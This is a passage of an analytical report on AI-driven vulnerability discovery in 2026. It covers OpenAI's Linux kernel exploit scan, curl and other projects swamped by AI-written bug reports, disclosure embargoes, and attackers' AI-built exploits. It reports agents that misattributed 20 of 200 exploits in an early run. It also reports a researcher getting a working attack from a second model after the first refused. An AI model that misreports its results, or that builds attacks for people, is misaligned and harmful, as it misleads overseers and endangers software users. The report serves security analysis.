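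PHP's maintainers then led the fix. Wiz, OpenAI and Cloudflare tested patches and prepared filters that could block attacks on sites that had not yet updated. Calif's account gives dates and names but not the number of runs, the false leads or the cost, so the case is weak evidence of how often a similar search would succeed.

### A thousand-fold search of Linux

OpenAI's Linux scan has better figures. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes a run in mid-October 2026 in which OpenAI's security team used a model the company had not yet released or named to look for local privilege escalation flaws. Such flaws let someone with an ordinary account gain the powers of root, the account that controls the whole machine. The ksmbd flaw that o3 reported differed in that a client could reach it over a network.

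The search ran in stages:

1. A first group of agents picked out the security-relevant parts of the kernel that ordinary users can reach. This left about 7% of more than 40 million lines, or roughly 3 million.
2. A second group read that code and reported 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours.
3. Triage agents tried to trigger each one in a virtual machine, a simulated computer. They reproduced 1,724 of them (74.7%) in 30 hours.
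4. Other agents tried to exploit the most promising bugs on a standard desktop version of Linux with its usual protections switched on. They produced 1,169 working root exploits and 291 demonstrations that leaked information.
5. The system grouped exploits that used the same flaw, which left 948 distinct flaws, and wrote a patch for each.

Some of the 584 candidates that failed the third stage were not mistakes. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that just 3% of the remaining findings came from incorrect analysis by the model. That is about 18 findings if the percentage refers to the 584, or about 69 if it refers to all candidates. Either would be a far lower error rate than the 50 false reports for each correct one that Heelan estimated for o3, but OpenAI judged its own model's errors.

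### What the 948 counts

The 948 are separate flaws that gave an ordinary user root access in at least one test. They are not CVE numbers, accepted reports or remote attacks. The 1,724 are reproduced bugs, not vulnerabilities reported to Linux's developers, and they include bugs that never led to an exploit.

The count of 948 is stricter than Mozilla's count of 180 high-severity Firefox bugs because it includes only flaws with a working exploit, while nobody had tried to exploit most of the Firefox bugs. It does not show how many of the flaws affect servers or phones, which often run the kernel with different features and protections.

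In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 had reached root through an unknown flaw instead of the one they were supposed to test. OpenAI tightened the instructions and added an automatic check that each exploit uses the right flaw. Without these changes, a 10% error rate would have meant that about 117 of the 1,169 exploits were credited to the wrong flaw. The errors also suggest that exploitable flaws were common enough for agents to run into them while looking for something else.

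OpenAI's researchers reviewed every exploit, patch and proposed severity rating before sending anything to the kernel's maintainers. The scan and manual analysis together took ten days. At four hours per flaw, reviewing all 948 would have taken about 3,800 hours, the equivalent of 47 people working eight hours a day for ten days. OpenAI must have used a large team or spent much less time on each flaw.

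In a sample of 166 exploits, the researchers also counted ten attack techniques they had not seen before. Outside kernel specialists told the researchers that the techniques were new to them too. OpenAI has withheld the details for safety reasons, so other researchers cannot check this.

### What the scan cost

The run used $1,213,430 in OpenAI API credits, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws. This average includes the cost of agents that found nothing, unlike the $50 figure for the run that found the OpenBSD flaw.

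OpenAI compared its cost with contest prizes of $20,000 and $70,000 for similar Linux attacks. At those prices, 948 exploits would earn about $19 million to $66 million, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars*. The article presents the higher figure as what OpenAI would have had to spend for people to find the flaws. But prizes are a poor measure of wages, because contest organisers pay for a few rare exploits and the price would collapse if someone offered them hundreds. OpenAI's cost figure also leaves out its reviewers, the engineers who built the system and earlier runs. At $100 an hour, the 3,800 hours of review in the example above would add about $380,000, raising that figure by less than a third.

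The cost per flaw would therefore still be low by ordinary standards. But OpenAI sells access to its models, and TechRadar said the report read "like guerilla marketing" for the unnamed model.

The scan is also a poor measure of progress between models. In June, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber had produced 24 root exploits for Linux. The later total is almost 40 times higher, but it came from a different model, and the June figure covered only flaws for which the system had automatically generated a demonstration. TechRadar does not report a test of both models in the same system with the same budget.

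### How much the kernel's maintainers accepted

By the end of the ten days, the main version of Linux contained patches for 61 of the 948 flaws (6%). Another 43 had patches waiting to go in, and a further 299 were under public discussion. Together these make 403, or 43% of the total.

Help Net Security treats the figures as a sign that the maintainers moved quickly. TechRadar treats them as evidence that some of the flaws were not new, because Linux's developers had patched 61 by the time OpenAI finished its analysis. If TechRadar is right, other people had found some of the flaws independently, and the number of patches doesn't show how much the maintainers accepted from OpenAI.

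OpenAI says the kernel's developers suggested that it report the most serious flaws first, and that it has since sent hundreds of reports and patches. It has not said how many the developers accepted, rejected or rated less severe. Linux patches usually name the person who reported the problem, so once OpenAI identifies its 948 flaws, outsiders can count how many repairs resulted from its reports and how many were already under way.

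## How open-source maintainers responded

OpenAI's Linux reports, like most of those in the earlier cases, went to open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers. Since January 2024, Daniel Stenberg has written about the AI-assisted reports that curl receives. He first complained that the reported flaws did not exist, but by 2026 he was complaining that there were too many real ones.

### Reports of invented flaws

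curl had paid for reports of real vulnerabilities since 2019. The money always attracted what Stenberg (2024), in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, calls "luck seekers", who searched the code for suspicious patterns and reported them without further analysis. They caused little trouble until chatbots could write their reports for them.

One person asked Bard, then Google's chatbot, to find a vulnerability in curl. The resulting report claimed that the code changes for CVE-2023-38545, a flaw curl had not yet disclosed, were already on the internet. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, pointed out when he published the report that Bard had hallucinated this. The reporter had mentioned Bard, so the team could close the case quickly.

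Later reports took longer to dismiss. One that Stenberg lists is titled "Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in strcpy() Leading to Remote Code Execution". strcpy is a standard C function that copies text without checking whether it will fit, so the claim is true only if curl somewhere copies text into a space that is too small. A language model can write this claim in seconds without finding such a place, and a maintainer then has to read the code and work out how long the text can be. Hackaday's *the curl project drops bug bounties due to ai slop* (2026) describes these reports as long and intimidating, with what look like clear exploits, and says reporters often argue when the project rejects a report.

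Asking the reporter for details did not always help. The forum thread *Certainly! Let me elaborate on the concerns raised by the triager* takes its title from one reporter's reply to curl. A comment in the thread discusses the reply, which the reporter had apparently produced by pasting the maintainer's question into a chatbot. The comment also relays Stenberg's point that people who don't speak English well may use a language model to describe a real bug, so robotic wording does not prove that a report is false.

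In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) wrote that each report occupied three or four of the seven people on curl's security team. Each of them spent perhaps half an hour on it, sometimes up to three hours, so one report could take 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Eight worthless reports had arrived in the week before he wrote. At half an hour each, one person would need four hours to read them all, and some of his colleagues might have only three hours a week for curl.

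By early July 2025, about 5% of that year's submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, so the team had to read about 20 reports to find one, which took at least 30 hours or so. Stenberg classed about 20% of submissions as "AI slop", meaning worthless reports that a model had clearly written. Most of the other failed reports showed no obvious sign of AI, although he often suspected it.

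### Rules, bans and the end of the bounty

In May 2025, according to a post quoted by Willison, Stenberg announced that everyone reporting a flaw to curl would have to say whether they had used AI to find it or write the report. Those who said yes could expect questions to test whether they understood their report. The project would also immediately ban anyone who sent slop.

Stenberg said in a talk covered by LWN, a Linux news site, that asking reporters whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. People he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little.

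The disclosure rule also came just before AI reports began to improve. When Stenberg announced it, he had not yet seen a valid report made with AI. Big Sleep's cookie report arrived three months later, followed by Joshua Rogers's lists of suspected bugs.

By July 2025 the bounty had led to 81 confirmed vulnerabilities for just over $90,000, or about $1,100 each. But it also encouraged people to submit chatbot-generated reports in the hope of being paid. Stenberg expected that ending it would drive away some skilled researchers and would not stop bad reports from people who sincerely believed they were helping.

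curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, called the decision an attempt to reduce "the terror reporting". LWN's *Stenberg* quotes his complaint that many reporters tried to make whatever they found look critical but rarely helped to improve curl. A notice from the project, quoted by Tsai, in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, warned: "We will ban you and ridicule you in public if you waste our time". Rogers thought ending the payments was a great idea, according to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*.

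### The valid share recovered, and the volume grew

Low-quality AI-generated reports had almost stopped by April 2026. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the share of reports that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to its 2024 level or slightly above it, and more of the remaining reports described real bugs.

| Period | Reports to curl | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
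|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Fewer than 2 a week, calculated from Stenberg's later comparison | About 15% |
| January to early July 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| Late May 2026 | More than 7 a week | No figure |
| First week of August 2026 | 7 | 1 of 7 |

When maintainers received two reports a week and 5% were valid, they had about one vulnerability to fix every ten weeks. At seven reports a week with 15% valid, they had about one every week, roughly ten times as many. They also had more invalid reports to read and reject, about six a week instead of two, even though the valid share had tripled.

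It is unclear how much of the improvement came from ending the bounty. The timing fits, but the tools were also getting better during those months. When Stenberg asked on Mastodon whether other maintainers saw the same trend, people from 27 other projects said yes, including the Linux kernel, Python, Django and Git. He calls the poll unscientific, and maintainers who had not seen the trend had less reason to answer. But ending curl's bounty cannot explain the change in other projects. The number of reports to curl also kept rising after the payments stopped, so money was not the main reason people sent them.

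### Why true reports are harder to handle

Maintainers can close a false report once they have refuted it, but after confirming a real vulnerability they still have to judge its importance, write a patch, find out when the bug entered the code, write an advisory and discuss everything with the reporter and the rest of the team. Stenberg spent almost all his days on this work in May 2026. Halfway through one release cycle, curl had 12 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication, a record for the project.

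Stenberg has worked on curl full-time since 2019, usually about 50 hours a week. Willison (2026) quotes a post in which Stenberg wrote that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. He also worried about his colleagues and thought he might soon have to work less. He wanted companies that use curl to pay for support contracts so that the project could hire more developers, but he did not expect much to change.

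Some readers told Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, to ignore reports made with AI. He replied that almost all the reports were now accurate, and that ignoring a real flaw because of how someone found it would leave users exposed. He also sells support for curl, so some customers have a contractual right to secure releases.

The new reports run to hundreds of lines, repeat themselves and often present ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities. In one week in April, six of seven reports did not qualify as vulnerabilities, and several recent ones had found only unclear documentation, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. But the reports often include a working test that triggers the problem, and writing one used to be among the hardest parts of a reporter's job. Stenberg would like reporters to write the first paragraph of each report themselves.

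In June, in *curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg (2026) announced that curl would handle no vulnerability reports in July and told researchers to come back on 3 August. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) called the break "possibly our best project decision in a long while".

The team had feared a rush of reports when it reopened. The first arrived after 30 minutes, but only seven came that week, and only one was confirmed as a vulnerability, of low severity, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. At the rate of late May, about 30 reports would have built up during July. Most of those apparently never came, perhaps because the finders lost interest or moved on to other software. That reduces the team's workload, but any flaw that a researcher found in July and never reported is still there for an attacker to find.

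### What other projects did

Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular open-source project used to receive two or three security reports a week, and a less popular one about one a month. By March 2026, some projects were getting hundreds at once. Many people who submitted reports could not answer follow-up questions about flaws that an AI had found for them. Robinson's estimates suggest that small projects had the least practice at handling many reports.

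Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation feared that the people who sort reports would burn out. According to heise's *To the point of burnout*, he argued that projects should treat worthless AI reports as malicious, even if the sender only wanted to save effort. He suggested using puzzles to block automated submissions, limiting the number of reports, and publishing the senders' names.

A researcher used AI agents to look for bugs in C extensions, the parts of Python packages written in C, and described the work on Python's discussion forum in *Systematically finding bugs in Python C extensions (575+ confirmed so far)*. The researcher cooperates with maintainers by sending them a few concrete findings and asking which kinds they want to hear about. This worked for many extensions, but the researcher still could not tell which bugs the developers of Python's main interpreter would accept.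 In a comment on LWN, the same researcher describes removing the test cases from reports and sending short lists of things to fix, because some maintainers prefer that. Stenberg, by contrast, welcomes test cases.

According to *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source*, Falcao's commentary from outside the Linux kernel project, the kernel's developers moved reports into a public channel where anyone can now check whether someone has already reported a bug. Falcao also praises Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, for sending fixes instead of more reports.

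### Which remedies have evidence behind them

HackerOne penalizes users whose reports are closed as not applicable. Stenberg called this a mild threat to established users and a pointless one to new users, who can return under another name. His experience with bans supports this view.

Others suggested a fee that reporters would get back if their report was good. Stenberg thought it would slow the flood but would be hostile in a project that wants to be open to everyone. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect the money, so curl never tried it. If curl refunded only confirmed vulnerabilities, about 85% of reporters in 2026 would lose their money, including many who had found real bugs.

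Falcao recommends refusing any report without a test that reproduces the problem, and estimates that this would cut the share of worthless reports by a factor of ten. The rule would stop some reports of invented flaws, but it would help curl less now. AI tools can easily produce such tests, and a test can prove that a bug exists without proving that it is a vulnerability.

The evidence for requiring a patch is better but still mixed. Trail of Bits said that projects had merged 37 of its changes by the launch of Patch the Planet. If these were among the 64 it had proposed, maintainers accepted 58% in about a week. But Trail of Bits employs skilled engineers who had arranged the work with each project. Stenberg found that patches written by AI tools usually did not fix a problem completely. Writing the patch is also only one of the jobs a vulnerability creates.

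In The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026), the security company Chainguard describes Athena, its collection of more than 40,000 findings in over 500 projects, for which it has more than 2,000 patches. Chainguard says that "generating fixes was never the bottleneck" and that the hard part is disclosing so many flaws responsibly. For its first batch, it chose 50 low-risk findings that the projects had already fixed in newer versions.

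### Ninety-nine reports out of thousands

When researchers check a flaw before reporting it, they take on work that maintainers would otherwise do. GitHub's Security Lab checks every report by hand, demonstrates the flaw and helps with the fix. Lab researcher Peter Stöckli credits this approach with a 95% fix rate in Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026). The figure is GitHub's own, and the lab can choose which flaws to report.

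GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, tested the approach on a larger scale in a pilot they described on 17 November 2026. They turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). The pilot was named after MDASH, a Microsoft scanner that uses one group of AI agents to look for flaws and another to challenge the findings, then removes duplicates and tries to prove the remaining findings (The Hacker News, 2026, *Microsoft's MDASH AI System Finds 16 Windows Flaws Fixed in Patch Tuesday*). Several of MDASH's developers came from Team Atlanta, which won the AI Cyber Challenge (iTnews, *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs*).

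People did the last part of the filtering, as the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) describes:

1. A Microsoft model scanned the code of AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty.
2. GitHub Security Lab removed duplicate findings.
3. Seven Microsoft researchers checked the remaining flaws by hand and worked out a fix for each, spending about two days per project.
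4. The team reported the results privately to the maintainers.

By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws (56%), and 14 of the fixes had reached an official release. The published figures do not show how many of the other 44 the maintainers had rejected and how many were still waiting for a fix.

ImageMagick's maintainers said that reading and understanding a security report used to take them 30 to 60 minutes before they could start on a fix. At that rate, if "thousands" means at least 2,000 findings, reading them all would take at least 1,000 hours, compared with 50 to 99 hours for the 99 reports. The researchers' checking took less time than reading all the findings would. It took about an hour per report if the two days per project were one person's working days, or nearly seven hours if all seven researchers spent two days on each project.

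The savings depend on what the filtering removed. GitHub and Microsoft have not said how many of the thousands were false, duplicates or real bugs too minor to report. In May, Microsoft also gave no false-positive rate for the Windows flaws that MDASH found. The six projects were also already receiving support from a GitHub security fund. A fairer test would send checked reports to some projects and unchecked reports to others, then compare how much time each group spent and how many flaws it fixed.

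Even when reports were good, maintainers' limited time held back the work. One Netty maintainer said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them was the hard part. This does not really contradict Chainguard, because a company can produce thousands of patches while the few people who know a project still have to review each one.

### Can a flaw stay secret until the fix is ready?

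The maintainers in the pilot had fixed 41 flaws whose repairs were not yet in a release. A fix in a project's public code can reveal the flaw before users can install the fix. Searching for such fixes used to be very hard and is now very easy, according to *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), a podcast episode with a researcher who studies them.

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, argues that attackers may need even less than a published fix. In August 2026 he fixed a path traversal flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for web servers. Such flaws let a specially written web address reach private files outside a server's public folder. He posted the fix for public discussion, which normally takes a few days, with a release a week or two later. Within about ten minutes, his own website was receiving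 requests attempting this kind of attack, according to Willison (2026).

Madhavapeddy then tested how much an attacker would need to know. One AI model refused to help for security reasons, but another, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote a working attack in under a minute from only a vague description, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec. He concluded that a rumour of a flaw can be enough to build an attack, so someone could have attacked cohttp well before the fix was public. This undermines embargoes, which rely on outsiders not working out the flaw while developers prepare a fix.

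The test supports his argument better than the ten-minute attack does. Automated programs constantly try path traversal on web servers, so the timing could be partly chance, and the requests alone do not show that an AI agent sent them. The repair was also public, so this was not a mere rumour. In the test, the model had only a description, but the flaw was of a simple, well-known type and Madhavapeddy had already identified the library. A flaw that depends on the timing of two threads, like the one in ksmbd, would probably be much harder to rebuild from a hint.

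Willison agreed that such speed seems incompatible with current embargo practice and called for new procedures. Schneier repeated the warning in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026), and InfoQ pointed to the need for faster patches and releases in *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). Google has since reported that at least one group of attackers can turn a newly released patch into a working attack without human help, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). That shortens the time users have to update, but it is not direct evidence that embargoes fail, because the fixes for these flaws are already public.

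Two embargoes failed that autumn because of leaks, starting with PHP2Shell's. In November, Calif published a Java flaw ahead of schedule because it had leaked, and the developers released their fixes that afternoon, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Someone with access may have passed on the details, as happened long before AI, and neither case shows that an agent rebuilt the flaw from hints.

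Projects have not settled on one approach. The kernel's public channel gives up some secrecy to reduce duplicate reports, and curl now also accepts reports of less serious flaws in public. Chainguard still keeps its most dangerous findings under embargo. On GitHub, researchers were using private reporting "at record scale" in November, according to Evans (2026), in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub*. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, is trying to protect paying customers sooner by letting them install patches written by AI agents before its engineers have finished testing them, though those customers risk installing a faulty patch.

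## What the public record leaves out

An embargo only delays publication, but many flaws never become public, or become public with no sign that AI found them. The documented cases are therefore not a fair sample of what AI systems have found. Some gaps make AI look stronger than it is, and others weaker.

### Attackers don't publish

Defenders publish flaws because users need to know about the fix. A flaw is worth most to an attacker, an intelligence agency or a broker who sells flaws while nobody else knows about it. TechInformed reports that 2025 was the first year in which Google attributed more zero-day attacks to companies that sell surveillance software than to state espionage groups. Such companies have no reason to reveal whether AI helps them.

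Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its yearly count of exploited zero-days may be incomplete. Every flaw in the 2025 count had a patch, so the count could not include any that attackers were still using undetected.

Outsiders mostly learn about attackers' tools when the attackers make mistakes. Google knew to look for CVE-2025-6965, the SQLite flaw it says attackers already had, only because its staff had found traces of the attackers' preparations. Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (November 2026) described a server that an attacker had left exposed on the internet. It held a system of AI agents that compared software before and after a security update, worked out what the update had fixed, and wrote and launched an attack.

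Google called this the first attack it had observed in which an AI system discovered and exploited flaws without human help. "Discovered" overstates what the system did, because the developers had already found and fixed those flaws. The models ran on the attacker's own machines, so no AI company could have seen the prompts. Google can spot misuse more easily when attackers use its own model, Gemini.

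Attackers keep quiet, so the public record probably understates how useful AI is for attacks. This matters most to people who plan defences, but nobody knows how large the understatement is.

### The exploit of May 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the best-documented case of attackers using AI to prepare a zero-day attack. Criminals were planning a mass attack on a popular open-source, web-based administration tool. Their Python script bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, but worked only for someone who already had a valid login. It exploited a logic flaw, an exception the developer had written into the program that contradicted the two-factor check.

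Google has "high confidence" that the criminals used an AI model to help find the flaw and write the exploit, for two reasons:

- The script looked like a language model's work. It had many explanatory comments, textbook formatting and an invented severity score.
- Language models are good at noticing this kind of contradiction, while fuzzers and static analysis tools look for crashes and known dangerous patterns.

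The style of the script is good evidence that a model wrote it, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. Someone could have found the flaw by hand, or bought it, and then asked a model to write the script. Google's second reason shows only that a model could have found the flaw. Google named neither the software nor the group, and CyberScoop reports that Google also withheld how it came across the exploit, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

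Later accounts went further than Google's. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) called this the first confirmed case, whereas Google wrote that it believed AI had been involved. AI Central (2026), a newsletter, wrote that attackers had used the exploit in the wild. Google said its discovery may have prevented such use, and according to SiliconANGLE, the criminals' own mistakes probably hindered it too.

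John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told CyberScoop that the case was "probably the tip of the iceberg". That is plausible, because an attacker can remove much of the evidence Google relied on by deleting the comments from a script, but one detected case cannot show how many others there are.

### How fast attackers use published finds

Attackers also use flaws that defenders have found with AI and published. The clearest example is CVE-2026-1731, the BeyondTrust flaw credited to Hacktron's agents. Greig (2026) reported in The Record that one group was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven days. The attackers stole data and installed cryptocurrency miners.

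Four days is fast but not unusual. VulnCheck (2026) counted roughly 200 CVEs that attackers exploited within 31 days in the first half of the year. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) gives the average time to exploitation as minus seven days, which means attacks often begin before a patch exists. Attackers could exploit the BeyondTrust flaw without logging in, so it would have attracted them no matter who found it.

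Google's researchers think AI helps attackers more with flaws that already have patches than with new ones. It may be easier to have a model compare a program before and after a patch than to search for an unknown flaw. Their figures fit this explanation but do not prove it. The monthly average of exploited zero-days rose from 8 in 2025 to 11 from January to August 2026, while the average for all exploited flaws rose from about 10.5 to about 18.

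The zero-day average depends heavily on August, when Rediff reports 22. The other seven months average between nine and ten, only slightly above the 2025 level. The August figure could be the start of a trend or the result of a single large campaign.

In ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam offered two explanations for the small rise. Either AI models are not yet good enough to find many important zero-days, or attackers are finding them in large numbers and keeping them hidden. He thinks the second is less likely. The first is hard to reconcile with the serious flaws AI found in PHP, Firefox and Linux in 2026. Attackers may also have little need for new flaws while so many users are slow to install patches.

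### Searches that found nothing

Companies have more reason to announce a serious flaw than a month of scanning that found nothing. Google did not publish how many runs it took to find its first SQLite flaw, and OpenSSL's advisories do not show how many suspected flaws AISLE's staff discarded.

Anthropic wrote in a May 2026 update that most of its roughly 50 Glasswing partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws, which implies that some found fewer. It gave totals for successful partners such as Cloudflare and Mozilla but described none that found little. It also reported that Cloudflare considers the model's false-positive rate better than that of human testers, but gave neither rate.

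Suppose 50 teams each spend $2,000 on a search that has a 1 in 20 chance of finding a serious flaw. Two or three of them will probably succeed and publish, and the rest will find their failures too dull to write up. A reader of the published reports will conclude that a serious flaw costs $2,000 to find, but the 50 teams together spent $100,000, or about $40,000 for each flaw found.

When failed searches go unpublished, AI looks stronger and cheaper than it is. This is most likely to mislead people deciding whether to pay for a search of their own.

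### Deadlines and quiet fixes

Anthropic's policy is to publish a flaw 90 days after reporting it, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. It says that serious bugs found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average. The details of a bug patched that quickly would still stay private for about two months, plus the time the finding spent waiting for review. Anthropic calls disclosed flaws a "lagging indicator" of what its models can do.

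Outsiders cannot easily check whether the deadlines are met. VulnCheck pointed out that the policy also allows 14-day extensions and broader exceptions. By late July, more than 150 of Anthropic's findings had passed the policy's deadline without an update, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). Anthropic added more than 1,100 entries to its ledger about a month later. But Garrity warns that the ledger's reveal dates do not match the days the entries became public, so readers cannot use those dates to measure the delay.

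This delay makes the newest models look weaker than they are in comparisons of CVE counts, because their finds have had less time to become public. Announced totals such as Anthropic's 10,000 appear long before outsiders can check them.

Some vulnerabilities are fixed without a public advisory. By May, developers had patched 75 of the serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported, but only 65 had public advisories. Anthropic used Claude to look for patches without advisories and said it was probably missing some.

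The gap is wider for software that a company runs itself. Google's researchers told ITPro that cloud providers routinely fix AI-found flaws in their live services without requesting a CVE number. Anthropic reports that customers using its Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly in their own code. Any of those flaws that were in private code will not appear in a public database. CVE counts therefore understate how much AI helps cloud providers and companies that scan their own software.

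### Counting the flaws credited to AI

CVE records have no standard field for whether AI found a flaw, so anyone counting such flaws has to rely on credits and announcements, which can be misleading. The advisory for the GRUB2 flaws that Microsoft found with Copilot's help does not mention Copilot, while Google counts the BeyondTrust flaw as an AI discovery even though The Stack credits a person with spotting it.

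VulnCheck, Garrity's employer, has made the most detailed public attempt. In April 2026, it found 75 CVE records that mentioned Anthropic, but only 40 credited Anthropic's researchers. The other 35 may mention the company for other reasons, such as a flaw in one of its products. Counting every mention would have nearly doubled the number of flaws credited to Anthropic's researchers. Ten of the records came from outside collaborations, and one named Project Glasswing, which Anthropic had announced the week before.

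In July VulnCheck used two datasets to count 1,061 CVEs credited to AI-assisted discovery. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all CVEs in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's 23,019 candidates had led to 126 CVEs by then, and The Next Web reports that attackers had exploited one of them. If all 126 are in VulnCheck's total, Anthropic accounted for about 12% of the AI-credited CVEs.

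Garrity concluded that AI-assisted discovery had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today". The figures support a narrower claim, that attackers have not singled out AI-found flaws so far. Three limits apply:

- With only 14 exploited flaws, chance has a large effect. The underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%.
- Many of the flaws are recent. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) notes that Glasswing began in April and Microsoft's MDASH in May. Attackers typically took about 80 days to exploit a flaw after publication, so they had had little time to use those found in June.
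- The total includes only flaws that someone credited to AI.

Many vulnerabilities found with AI may not be credited to it. Google had published 378 CVEs for its Chrome browser by mid-May 2026, compared with 194 in all of 2025. Garrity told Cyber Daily (2026) that he suspected AI was behind the increase but had no "concrete confirmation" of which tools were involved. SecurityWeek also reported that Google had not attributed the flaws to AI. At the 2025 rate, Chrome would have had about 73 CVEs by mid-May. If AI found all of the additional 305 and VulnCheck counted none of them, VulnCheck's total should be almost 30% higher.

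Missing credits make AI look less capable of finding flaws than it is, especially at large software companies that find most of their flaws internally. They may also distort the exploitation rate, because attackers are presumably less likely to exploit a flaw that the software's maker finds and patches at once.

### Google's comparison of AI finds with the rest

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers disclosures and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. Monthly CVE disclosures doubled during 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. The researchers also picked out the flaws that AI had probably found and compared them with the others, using Google's own risk ratings instead of CVSS. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) gives these results:

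| Share of flaws | Probably found by AI | Found by other means |
|---|---|---|
| Can let an attacker run code remotely | 50% | 26% |
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| Above medium (the remainder) | 3% | 3% |

The article's title claims more than the table shows. AI finds include more medium-risk flaws and fewer trivial ones than other finds, but flaws above medium risk are equally rare in both groups. Attackers concentrate on the flaws that Google rates High Risk, which made up 75 of the 141 that Google saw exploited from January to August.

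Google reported that 50% of the flaws found with AI allowed remote code execution, compared with 26% of other finds. Its researchers say the difference probably reflects where people point the tools, and this could explain all of it. Suppose 60% of the flaws in internet-facing servers allow remote code execution, compared with 20% in other software, no matter who finds them. If 75% of AI finds and 15% of other finds came from such servers, the shares allowing remote code execution would be 50% and 26%, matching Google's figures even if AI were no better at finding dangerous flaws.

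The comparison can therefore make AI look stronger to a company that wants to scan ordinary internal software. A better test would compare AI and other methods on the same programs. Help Net Security also does not report how many flaws AI found, so readers cannot tell how much the percentages might vary by chance.

Google's overall exploitation rate, 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, is much lower than VulnCheck's 1.4%. VulnCheck recorded 495 exploited flaws in six months, while Google recorded 141 in eight months, so the two evidently collect or judge the evidence differently. Comparing VulnCheck's 1.3% rate for AI-found flaws with Google's overall 0.23% therefore doesn't show that attackers prefer AI-found flaws.

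### A sample full of C code

Most of the published cases involve open-source software written in C or C++, including SQLite, OpenSSL, GRUB2, FFmpeg, Firefox and several operating system kernels. Anyone can download the code, OSS-Fuzz often supplies a working build, and AddressSanitizer can show whether a memory error is real. This makes it easier to search for vulnerabilities and publish the results.

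Attackers choose their targets differently. According to CyberScoop, content management systems, the software behind many websites, accounted for almost a third of the exploited flaws that VulnCheck recorded in the first half of 2026. Devices at the edge of company networks, such as firewalls, accounted for almost 14%, and operating systems for almost 9%. In 2025, 43 of the 90 zero-days that Google counted were in business technology, much of which customers cannot inspect.

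This imbalance makes AI look stronger to companies that depend on closed commercial products, because many of the published successes relied on source code and a crash check, which those companies do not have. XBOW's results on live websites show that AI can find flaws without source code, but outsiders can check far fewer of those results.

The published cases probably understate how well AI can find logic flaws, because a team that can't confirm a flaw with a crash may avoid looking for them or discard a correct report. The two-factor bypass in the May 2026 exploit was a logic flaw. Defenders who judge by the published cases may therefore underestimate what a model can do for an attacker, who can check a suspected bypass by trying it.

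### What collisions can reveal

Researchers can use collisions to estimate how many flaws remain unpublished. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and count how many are marked.

Suppose two teams search the same program. One finds 40 flaws and the other finds 30, and six flaws appear on both lists. The second team's list works like the second catch. The first team had already found 6 of those 30 flaws, or 20%. If it found 20% of all the flaws, its 40 finds imply a total of 200. This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

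total ≈ (finds in search 1 × finds in search 2) / finds in both = 40 × 30 / 6 = 200

Together the teams found 64 different flaws, so about 136 would remain. The estimate depends heavily on how many flaws the two teams had in common. With three shared flaws the estimated total would be 400, and with 12 it would be 100.

The method assumes that a flaw found by one team is no more or less likely to be found by the other. This assumption is wrong if some flaws are easier for everyone to find. In the example below, the program has 1,000 flaws, of which 20 are easy to find.

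| Flaws | Actual number | Found by search 1 | Found by search 2 | Expected in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
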